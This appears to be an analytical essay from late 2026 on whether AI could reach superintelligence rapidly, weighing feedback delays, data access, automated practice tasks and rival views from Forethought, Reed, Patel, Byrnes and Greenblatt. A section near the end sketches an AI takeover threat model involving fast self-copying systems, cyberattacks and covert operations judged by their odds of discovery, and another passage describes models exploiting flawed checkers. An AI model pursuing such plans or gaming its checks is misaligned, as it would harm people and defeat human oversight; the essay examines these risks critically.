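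In an earlier essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) found it "super implausible" that automated researchers without the basic learning abilities of children would solve a problem that people had worked on for most of a century. The mathematics of late 2026 makes this less implausible, because AI systems that learn much less efficiently than people found proofs that people had missed for decades, without having to learn like children.

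Forethought does expect a shortage of data to slow the research itself. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of tutorials, forum answers and codebases. When AI invents a successor to the transformer, no such material will exist for it, and a model that matches people at using existing techniques may do worse than them with the ones it invents. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax" and argues that it slows every step by roughly the same proportion. If going from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI would have taken four months and the next stage one month, they might take six months and six weeks, so progress would still accelerate. Forethought would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of the intelligence explosion.

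One reader of Forethought's essay argued that a self-sustaining explosion may be difficult or impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people, because research taste has to keep up with a moving frontier. If so, the essay has the order wrong, because the explosion would need efficient learning to start and so could not be what produces it.

### Getting hold of the experience

An AI that learns efficiently still needs data to learn from. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras, four months would yield more than 300 years of experience per job. It guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to automate most work within a year of an intelligence explosion.

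The recordings would cover many people but only a short time. A thousand managers could record every hiring decision they made in those four months, but almost none of the footage would show whether the people they hired were any good. This hardly matters for skills that people mostly show in the act, such as operating a machine. But for judgement about slow-moving things, a model trained on the recordings would learn to imitate the managers, so it would at most reach the level of the best human.

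*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a July 2026 report by the news site Transformer, gives Reed's view of a similar, hypothetical plan in which every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC would wear a camera, narrate their work and answer the AI's questions. Reed suspects that the AI would first need months of such data, that the first attempt would fail, and that learning to use this new kind of data would take longer still. These problems could add several years. Tom Davidson of Forethought told the site that "the market economy will find a way".

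Companies may also refuse to share their data. According to Forethought, the best way to sell AI to businesses at present is to promise never to train on their data, because that data often sets them apart from competitors. An AI company could offer more than the data's owner would ever earn from it, or train a model for that customer only. But bargaining can fail even when everybody could gain. Forethought imagines a sandwich industry in which a bread firm, a butter firm and a cheese firm each make $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry makes $9. If only two sell, it makes $5, but the holdout takes $4 because its ingredient is now the scarce one, leaving the two sellers with less than before. An equal split of the $9 would give each firm $3, so each could do better by being the only holdout.

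AI is already widely deployed, and for coding this is a good answer to Reed, who makes an exception for it. Anthropic uses Claude for its own coding and learns at once when Claude's code breaks something. In other work, a session usually ends before the result is known. For example, a founder gets help with a pitch and closes the window, and the investor decides a month later.

In the meantime, AI companies pay for substitutes. A commenter on an Epoch AI post expects that by the time AI research is automated, they will have spent tens of billions of dollars on custom training environments covering every aspect of knowledge work. That would leave fewer skills unpractised than Reed fears, but the commenter sees it as a reason to doubt a rapid takeoff, since progress that takes so much effort is unlikely to explode through software alone. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds such environments,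 told Transformer that the work depends on scarce human experts and that rushing it would "just produce slop".

### Patel's explosion by way of jobs

Patel agrees with Reed that experience is the main source of skill, but expects it to have a much larger effect than Reed does. Once AI has continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after deployment, many copies could do different jobs and a central model could absorb what they all learned. Patel calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". In a passage quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he argues that it might happen even without further improvements to the algorithms.

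Pooling would give AI more experience with rare problems than any person could get. If a problem turns up in one consulting job in 10,000, a consultant who does a job a week would meet it about once in two centuries, while a million AI consultants working at the same pace would meet it 100 times a week. Patel expects diminishing returns, though. The first thousand agents learn a great deal, the next thousand less, and the millionth may never meet anything important that the others missed. Adding agents also doesn't shorten the wait to find out whether a five-year plan worked.

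In December 2025 Patel thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. He didn't expect the first company to make progress on it to gain a runaway lead, because rivals would soon copy the method. His *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, puts more weight on the advantage of being ahead. The best model attracts the most demanding work, learns the most from it and gets further ahead. Keeping a model private would then slow its learning. Anthropic used Mythos internally from February and released it to the public in June, and a company whose models learned on the job would lose four months of learning by waiting that long. If Patel is right, the fastest route to superintelligence involves deploying models in millions of workplaces, which is hard to hide.

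### Hurricanes

Weather forecasting is a useful test because the weather shows within days how accurate each forecast was, whoever made it. WPLG Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) dates AI weather models to around 2022. Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reports that by September 2026, Google DeepMind's model was beating the US National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days. It had also beaten them at most forecast ranges the year before.

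The comparison puts the human forecasters at a disadvantage because they deliberately give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts steady. A city can't reverse its evacuation plans every six hours, and DeepMind's forecasts do shift around between updates. But the forecasters also had an advantage, because they could see the model's output. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the center began using the model in its official forecasts in 2025. The model only matches the official forecast on storm strength, and an older method that combines several models and corrects their biases has done better than both.

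No expert had to recognise a better-than-human forecast for this to happen, because the error could be measured in nautical miles once the storm arrived. The ceiling argument fails for skills like this.

Reed's argument holds up better. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a model trained on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms. The world has only about 90 tropical storms a year, so 5,000 of them represent more than half a century. The model didn't have to wait that long because weather agencies had already recorded the results. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day ones, an improvement that had previously taken about a decade. Slow feedback is much less of an obstacle when this kind of archive exists, but Reed says most skills lack one.

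Weather also supports the case for simulation, provided that measurements keep correcting it. DeepMind's model is a simulator built from observations, and it can produce a 15-day forecast in under a minute. Without enough correction, though, a simulator can be wrong in important ways. In 2025 the European weather centre's AI model predicted storms' tracks very well but underestimated their strength so badly that historical averages would have been more accurate. Discovering this error required real storms, but reducing it didn't require rebuilding the model. In August 2026 its developers introduced a simple adjustment that cut the error in strength to a third of its previous size when they tried it on the 2025 storms.

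Customers and competitors respond to what a company does, whereas a forecast doesn't change a storm's course. Reed credits the researcher Herbie Bradley with a related point, that the mix of tasks in the economy may shift as AI takes over some of them. Records of how people behaved before AI would then become less useful just as AI began to act on them.

### Hypotheses waiting for a test

In the feedback it offers, science falls between weather forecasting and markets. Nature doesn't react to predictions, but many results take months or years to arrive. If AI speeds up thinking more than testing, untested hypotheses will accumulate.

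Science can still get faster while that backlog grows. Suppose a laboratory used to have 10 ideas a month and test all of them. With AI it has 20 and tests 12, so the backlog grows by 8 a month even though it runs 20% more tests. It can also choose the 12 most promising ideas, and will learn more from each test if the AI is any good at ranking them. This gain is limited, because past a certain point the laboratory has to run more tests to learn more.

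### Ceiling or delay

A ceiling is a level of skill that more time would not raise, while a delay only moves the date at which AI gets past it. For skills that depend on trial and revision, a rough formula is

time to learn = number of rounds × wait for each result

Suppose a skill takes 20 rounds of feedback to learn, with each round building on the last. Learning it would take 100 days if the wait for feedback were five days, five years if it were three months, and 40 years if it were two years. A learner that needed only 5 rounds would take 25 days, 15 months and 10 years. Running many trials at once can reduce the number of rounds by making each one more informative, but it can't shorten the wait. Forethought expects large improvements in sample efficiency, but these would also reduce only the number of rounds.

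| Skill | When the result arrives | What else limits practice | Ceiling or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting a storm's track | Days | Little, since decades of records exist | Neither so far |
| Designing and selling a product | Weeks to months | Customers and rivals react | Short delay, which recurs as the market changes |
| Designing drones for a war | Often days | Few people outside the armed forces get the results | Delay until someone grants access |
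| Driving a car | Seconds | Mistakes kill people | Delay of years |
| Developing a drug | Years | Each trial needs patients | Delay of years per round |
| Winning a presidency | Years | Very few attempts | Close to a ceiling on direct practice |

Driving shows that quick feedback doesn't guarantee quick progress. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars have taken decades. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose case study Transformer cites, attribute the slow progress to safety and other practical limits on how fast each version can learn from the one before. Driverless taxis now operate in some places, which is some evidence that such limits aren't permanent.

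In medicine, the problem is how long feedback takes. Learning which drugs slow human ageing might take 60 years, and both sides of the dispute accept that some experiments will delay even a very capable AI. Researchers can shorten the wait by measuring an early sign, such as a change in the blood, instead of how long people live. But an AI that searches hard for drugs that improve the early sign will also find some that improve nothing else. Someone therefore has to keep checking the sign against real outcomes, which means waiting for those outcomes to occur.

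Reed's own example, the presidency, comes closest to a true ceiling. Suppose an AI has a campaign strategy that wins 60% of the time against an evenly matched opponent. A standard statistical test would need about 200 elections to distinguish it reliably from a strategy that wins half the time. At one election every four years, that would take nearly 800 years, and the electorate would change within eight. People and machines can therefore learn almost nothing from wins and losses. A candidate's advisers learn instead from polls, local races and how crowds respond to a speech, which all provide feedback much sooner. An AI could learn from far more of these than any adviser could, but each only partly predicts who wins the presidency.

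## What a rapid rise to superintelligence would require

If language models keep improving the way they do now, a foom needs four conditions to hold at about the same time:

1. Skills pass the point where people can judge the work, either because some signal still ranks it correctly or because skill carries over from tasks that computers can check.
2. AI systems write their own practice tasks, in great variety, with checks that stay correct as the tasks get harder.
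3. Each improvement in AI research brings the next one sooner, although ideas get harder to find and the supply of chips barely grows in so short a time.
4. Outside the laboratory, AI learns from very few attempts, because many results there take months or years to arrive.

Some of these conditions can replace others. An exact check makes human judgement unnecessary, so in programming and mathematics, meeting the second condition also meets the first. Strong transfer would remove most of the need for the second, since a model that became a better historian by proving theorems wouldn't need history tasks. Experience from real jobs could replace both, but progress would then be only as fast as those jobs. A much better learning method might meet every condition except the third.

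Nothing replaces the third requirement. More chips would also speed up research, but companies have to build the data centres first, so a rise that depends on more chips would take years.

Treating the four conditions as independent makes a foom look less likely than it is. As an illustration, if the third has a 40% chance of holding, the others have a 50% chance each, and all are independent, the chance of a foom is 0.4 × 0.5³ = 5%. If there is also a 30% chance that automated researchers find a learning method that meets the other three conditions together, the total becomes 0.4 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.125) ≈ 16%, about three times as high.

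Estimates of the third condition vary widely. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In terms of Yudkowsky's k, the number of further improvements that each improvement sets off, that would put k between 0.1 and 0.2. The whole chain then adds up to

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

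or 1.11 to 1.25 times the original improvement. Self-improvement would be a bonus of 11% to 25%. Naam wrote in September, and one of his reasons was that he could find no sign of acceleration. METR's November report on Anthropic weakens that reason, but it doesn't show that k is above 1.

Small self-improvement loops already exist. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), a survey on a Chinese business news site, describes a system called ELITE that modifies the software around a model, such as its tools and memory. ELITE raised the model's score on a hard programming benchmark from 60.0% to 85.6% without changing the model. In another experiment, a model with 27 billion weights directly edited its own weights. It improved for eight consecutive rounds and gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not practised, while smaller models did not improve or got worse. Both experiments used tasks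 that computers can score.

### A billion practice tasks

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on LessWrong, estimated how many tasks a company could afford to train on if AI wrote them. One gigawatt of computing power costs about $12 billion a year, so three months cost $3 billion. If a large model costs $10 per million tokens to run, that buys

$3 billion ÷ $10 = 300 million batches of a million tokens = 300 trillion tokens

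A task with 16 attempts of 20,000 tokens each uses 320,000 tokens and costs $3.20, so the budget covers about 940 million tasks.

Each of Mechanize's tasks takes an engineer a week to write. At that rate, a billion tasks would take about 20 million years of work, so people could never write them all. Nesov thinks that largely automating task writing would make language models more self-sufficient, and that people might call this "prosaic RSI" (recursive self-improvement), although it wouldn't produce a fundamentally new way of thinking. It might also make the models' abilities less uneven. He expects companies to automate task writing during training well before deployed models can do it for themselves, because learning after deployment allows far fewer attempts.

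Nesov's estimate of a billion tasks depends heavily on their length. With attempts of 600,000 tokens, about the point where Greenblatt saw Claude Opus 4.6 become lazy, each task costs $96 and the budget covers 31 million. The estimate also leaves out the cost of checking. In one study that 虎嗅网 describes, verification accounted for 75% to 94% of the total cost of self-improvement. That share would reduce the original billion tasks to between 60 and 240 million. Even so, computing power doesn't look like the main obstacle to meeting the second condition.

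Making the checks correct is a bigger problem, and adding more tasks doesn't solve it. Suppose a checker passes every correct attempt but also 2% of the wrong ones.

| Share of attempts that are correct | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 1% | 66% |
| 0.1% | 95% |

The same checker is nearly perfect on tasks the model has half mastered but mostly wrong on tasks at the edge of its ability, where it could gain new abilities. As with judges, random mistakes would only add noise, but a model can learn to exploit consistent ones, such as accepting wrong answers that a missing test would have caught.

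When one model writes both the task and the check, its misunderstandings affect both. A model that misjudges which historical explanations are convincing could write a million history tasks that all reward the same mistake. Running a program or checking a proof largely avoids this problem, as the experiments with self-made tasks showed. Nesov's billion tasks are therefore most plausible in programming and mathematics, where AI is already strongest.

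One LessWrong commenter suggested that a model could get around this limit by using the reasoning it has learned to formulate new tasks, training on them, and repeating the process, so that new concepts build up over many rounds. The commenter thought that automating the routine work of AI research might be enough to start this loop, and that the largest models of 2028 or 2029 could probably do that work. But the loop might run slowly at first, even without human involvement.

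### Byrnes's new kind of learner

The four conditions assume that the AI that improves is a language model. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, expects a rapid rise to superintelligence but thinks language models will never get there.

*Foom & Doom 1* argues that language models lack a fairly simple "core of intelligence", and cites the human brain as evidence that one exists. The cortex consists largely of one repeating structure, which the post interprets as running a general learning algorithm that nobody yet understands. People with the same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, though evolution had prepared them for none of these. A person can work out how to run a restaurant without first training on thousands of restaurant owners' emails or in a simulated restaurant.

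Byrnes expects someone to discover this algorithm or copy it from the brain, probably in 5 to 25 years. He guesses that such an AI could learn everything from scratch, up to human level, on something like a single gaming graphics chip. That is less than a thousandth of the computing power used to train language models in 2022. Once the new method does anything impressive, he thinks superintelligence would take another 0 to 30 person-years of research, compared with millions in the *AI 2027* scenario. He expects that step to take at most about two years, and it might happen within a single training run.

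Byrnes expects such a sharp rise because the new method would not get a head start from imitating people. AlphaZero had to learn from scratch, so reaching the level of a skilled player was the hard part, and the same process then took it well past that level. He thinks a brain-like AI would do the same in every field. Recursive self-improvement could speed up the last stage but isn't necessary.

The resulting AI would still need time to learn new subjects. In Byrnes's example, an AI that has never encountered cryptocurrency spends a day reading and experimenting, and then understands it better than any expert. Learning this way would get around the shortage of graders and practice tasks. But it would not shorten a drug trial, so even this foom would produce superhuman learning ability some time before superhuman medicine.

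Byrnes has argued that no system, including a language model, can learn continual learning by imitation. A network trained on records of people learning chess can copy a beginner or a master, because the records contain both. But to behave like someone who has spent years on a game that appears in no record, it would have to do that learning itself. The only practical way to find out where millions of learning steps lead is to carry them out, changing the weights each time. A model with fixed weights can keep new ideas only in its context, the text it is currently working with. Byrnes expects it to fail once that text contains many interlocking concepts that were absent from training, and he thinks RLVR can't fix this either.

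The weights don't have to stay fixed, though. One commenter imagined a million copies of a Claude model each working for a week, with the next model training on their experiences a month later. Byrnes accepts that such a system could count as continual learning, but he attributes the learning to the program that updates the weights rather than to imitation. He expects it to go wrong because the model would train on its own mistakes and grow more confident in them.

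For example, suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. If it trains on a fair sample of its own answers, those shares stay the same on average. If the sampling favours likelier answers enough to square the odds each round, A's share rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%, whether or not A is right. Improvement requires a step that separates good answers from bad ones. Proof checkers, experiments and customers can do this for a language model, so the dispute over continual learning is partly the old dispute over graders. Byrnes points out that human mathematicians built up their subject without proof checkers, and he doubts that language models could do the same.

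Byrnes used to say that language models would "plateau". In June 2026 he withdrew the word but kept his view that they may keep getting better at some things and always remain bad at others that matter a great deal. He compared them to chess engines, which keep improving. Stockfish 18 crushes Stockfish 17, which crushes Stockfish 16, but he wrote that no chess engine is going to take over the world, and that a chess engine would still be stuck at 50% on a test that was half chess puzzles and half sports trivia.

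This version is more accurate but harder to test, because no result in mathematics can refute it. Byrnes does name a task that current AI can't do, which is to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. If a language model did this, it would be strong evidence against his view, but the test would take years.

In 2025 Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to show that a simple idea can stay hidden for a long time despite large rewards for finding it, but the proof that Alpöge produced with Claude is enormously long. Byrnes also expected language models to help invent the next kind of AI only in the way that software libraries and search engines do. A system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis is a much better research assistant than that. However, the search for a proof had an exact checker, which the search for the brain's algorithm lacks.

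### Greenblatt's case for a slower rise

In his reply to Byrnes's essay, Greenblatt argued that weaker versions of the new method would come first, perhaps combined with language models, and would blend into existing trends. The first useful versions would be inefficient and run on huge clusters. He expected someone to use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automated large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

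A simple core can also take a long time to find. Greenblatt thought a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet researchers took many years to discover it.

He used Go to estimate the gap between human and superhuman ability. Judging by AlphaZero, going from a skilled player, 2 standard deviations above the median, to a strongly superhuman one, at 7.5, would take about 30 to 300 times as much computing power. But he expected that in practice AI would gain only about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computing power when it reached the level of the best people. At that rate, the same 5.5 standard deviations would take 10^(5.5/1.2), or nearly 40,000, times as much.

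These figures count against Byrnes only if the early systems are large. If one chip is enough for human-level AI, 40,000 times as much compute means 40,000 chips, and Nesov's one-gigawatt data centre has about 400,000. A company could make that jump almost at once, provided that training can be spread over many chips. If the first human-level system already needs a whole data centre, the same jump would take many years of construction or better algorithms. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how efficient the first working version would be, which nobody can measure yet.

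Another reader argued that evolution works by small steps, so the brain's algorithm should consist of many parts that were each useful when they appeared. If there are 20 such innovations, researchers might find a few, build a mediocre general AI, and then need years to find the rest. Byrnes answered that a half-finished version of the algorithm would probably do only what language models can already do, so hardly anyone would notice it until it was almost complete. A third commenter compared this to copying a modern steam engine piece by piece. Steam engines developed through many cruder working versions, but the copy may do nothing until the last piece is in place.

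Byrnes's answer explains why a slow discovery could look sudden from outside. It gives less reason to think that the remaining research would be short, because that depends on which pieces are missing when the system first impresses people. Greenblatt's forecast is also supported by developers' strong commercial reasons to combine a promising new method with the language models they already own, though Byrnes thinks adding imitation would hold the new method back. Both views are guesses about an algorithm that doesn't exist yet, but Byrnes's scenario matters here because a shortage of verifiers would not prevent it.

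### Danger without superhuman skill at everything

One commenter on Biddulph's post about judges argued that an AI could threaten humanity even if, as the ceiling argument holds, it never surpassed people at persuasion or strategy. The commenter imagined a system that is superhuman in speed, mathematics, programming, cyberattacks and copying itself, but only as good as a strong human expert at persuasion, deception, planning and research. A reply went further and suggested that a digital copy of a competent person with an IQ of 130 would probably be enough, given the same speed and ability to make copies.

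If 10,000 copies of an AI each work 50 times as fast as a person, they do 500,000 person-years of expert work in a year. They can try many plans at once, and their programming skill gives them access to machines that can run more copies. None of this requires a grader that can recognise superhuman persuasion.

The strongest objection to this argument is that the rest of the world would have similar systems. If many companies and governments have AI that is superhuman at programming, they can find and repair the weaknesses that a hostile system would need. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom Byrnes discusses, calls such unexploited opportunities "free energy" and suggests that well-behaved AI could use them up first. The hostile system would also depend on people for electricity and new chips, at least initially, and thinking faster wouldn't make factories or human negotiations run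 50 times as fast. Running more copies would also increase the risk of discovery. If each of 500 covert operations has an independent 1% chance of exposure, the chance that all of them stay hidden is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

Byrnes replies that the amount of free energy depends on the AI's ability, so a world with nothing left for an average AI to exploit may still have plenty for a far more capable one. This answers the objection well for a foom, in which one system leaps ahead of all the defenders, but less well for the uneven system in the original argument, because that system's rivals would have much the same strengths.

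But defenders' advantage only helps if they use it in time, and if they rely on copies of the same model, those copies may share the fault that made the original dangerous. An AI could also cause a catastrophe without taking over the world, for example if it killed millions of people in an attack and was shut down a week later. A ceiling on unverifiable skills would therefore make a takeover harder, but it wouldn't make AI safe.

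### Three scenarios

A foom happens if the four conditions hold or a new learning method makes most of them unnecessary. If progress is fast but uneven, AI transforms mathematics, programming and much of AI research, while research judgement and other skills that are hard to score improve more slowly. If deployment sets the pace, those skills go well past the human level, but only as fast as AI can collect experience from real work.

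| What to watch | Foom | Fast but uneven | Paced by deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for software efficiency to double, with chips held constant | Gets shorter each time | Stays the same or gets longer | Stays the same or gets longer |
| Research judgement, as blinded experts assess it | Passes the best researchers soon after AI takes over the work | Stays well behind mathematics | Rises as companies collect the results of real projects |
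| Skill in fields with slow feedback | Jumps after a few real trials | Changes little | Improves first where AI does the most work |
| The cost of the next round of improvement | Falls | Rises | Depends on the price of data and access |

Evidence up to December 2026 best fits fast but uneven progress. AI writes more than 75% of Google's production code, but Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that only 11.9% of the proposed changes went through with little human involvement. Lorica notes that it is unclear how well METR's finding of a twofold speedup applies to complex real-world work.

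That could change quickly, and forecasts have been too low before. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is almost fully automated by the end of that year. If Claude were leading the research by then and chose experiments well, a rapid rise to superintelligence would become much more plausible.

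Cotra's point that faster research uses up ideas sooner suggests a test that could count against a rapid rise to superintelligence. If Anthropic's models kept improving and the supply of chips kept growing as before, but the company's progress fell back towards its old rate, the feedback would be too weak to produce one.

The most direct test is whether software doublings get shorter, but it takes time. Suppose a doubling now takes six months. If each one takes 0.87 times as long as the last, the first three take 6, 5.2 and 4.5 months. If each takes 1.13 times as long, they take 6, 6.8 and 7.7 months. The two cases are the same after the first doubling and only about five months apart after the third. Errors in measuring efficiency could easily hide that difference for the first year.

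Outsiders may not get the figures. METR reports that Anthropic said its redactions removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. A company with better methods for accelerating research has more reason to hide the evidence that they work. If deployment sets the pace of progress, the signs would be easier to find, because they would appear in customers' results and in contracts for data. Byrnes's foom might leave no sign in any of these places, since he expects that a small group with about ten rented chips could produce it.
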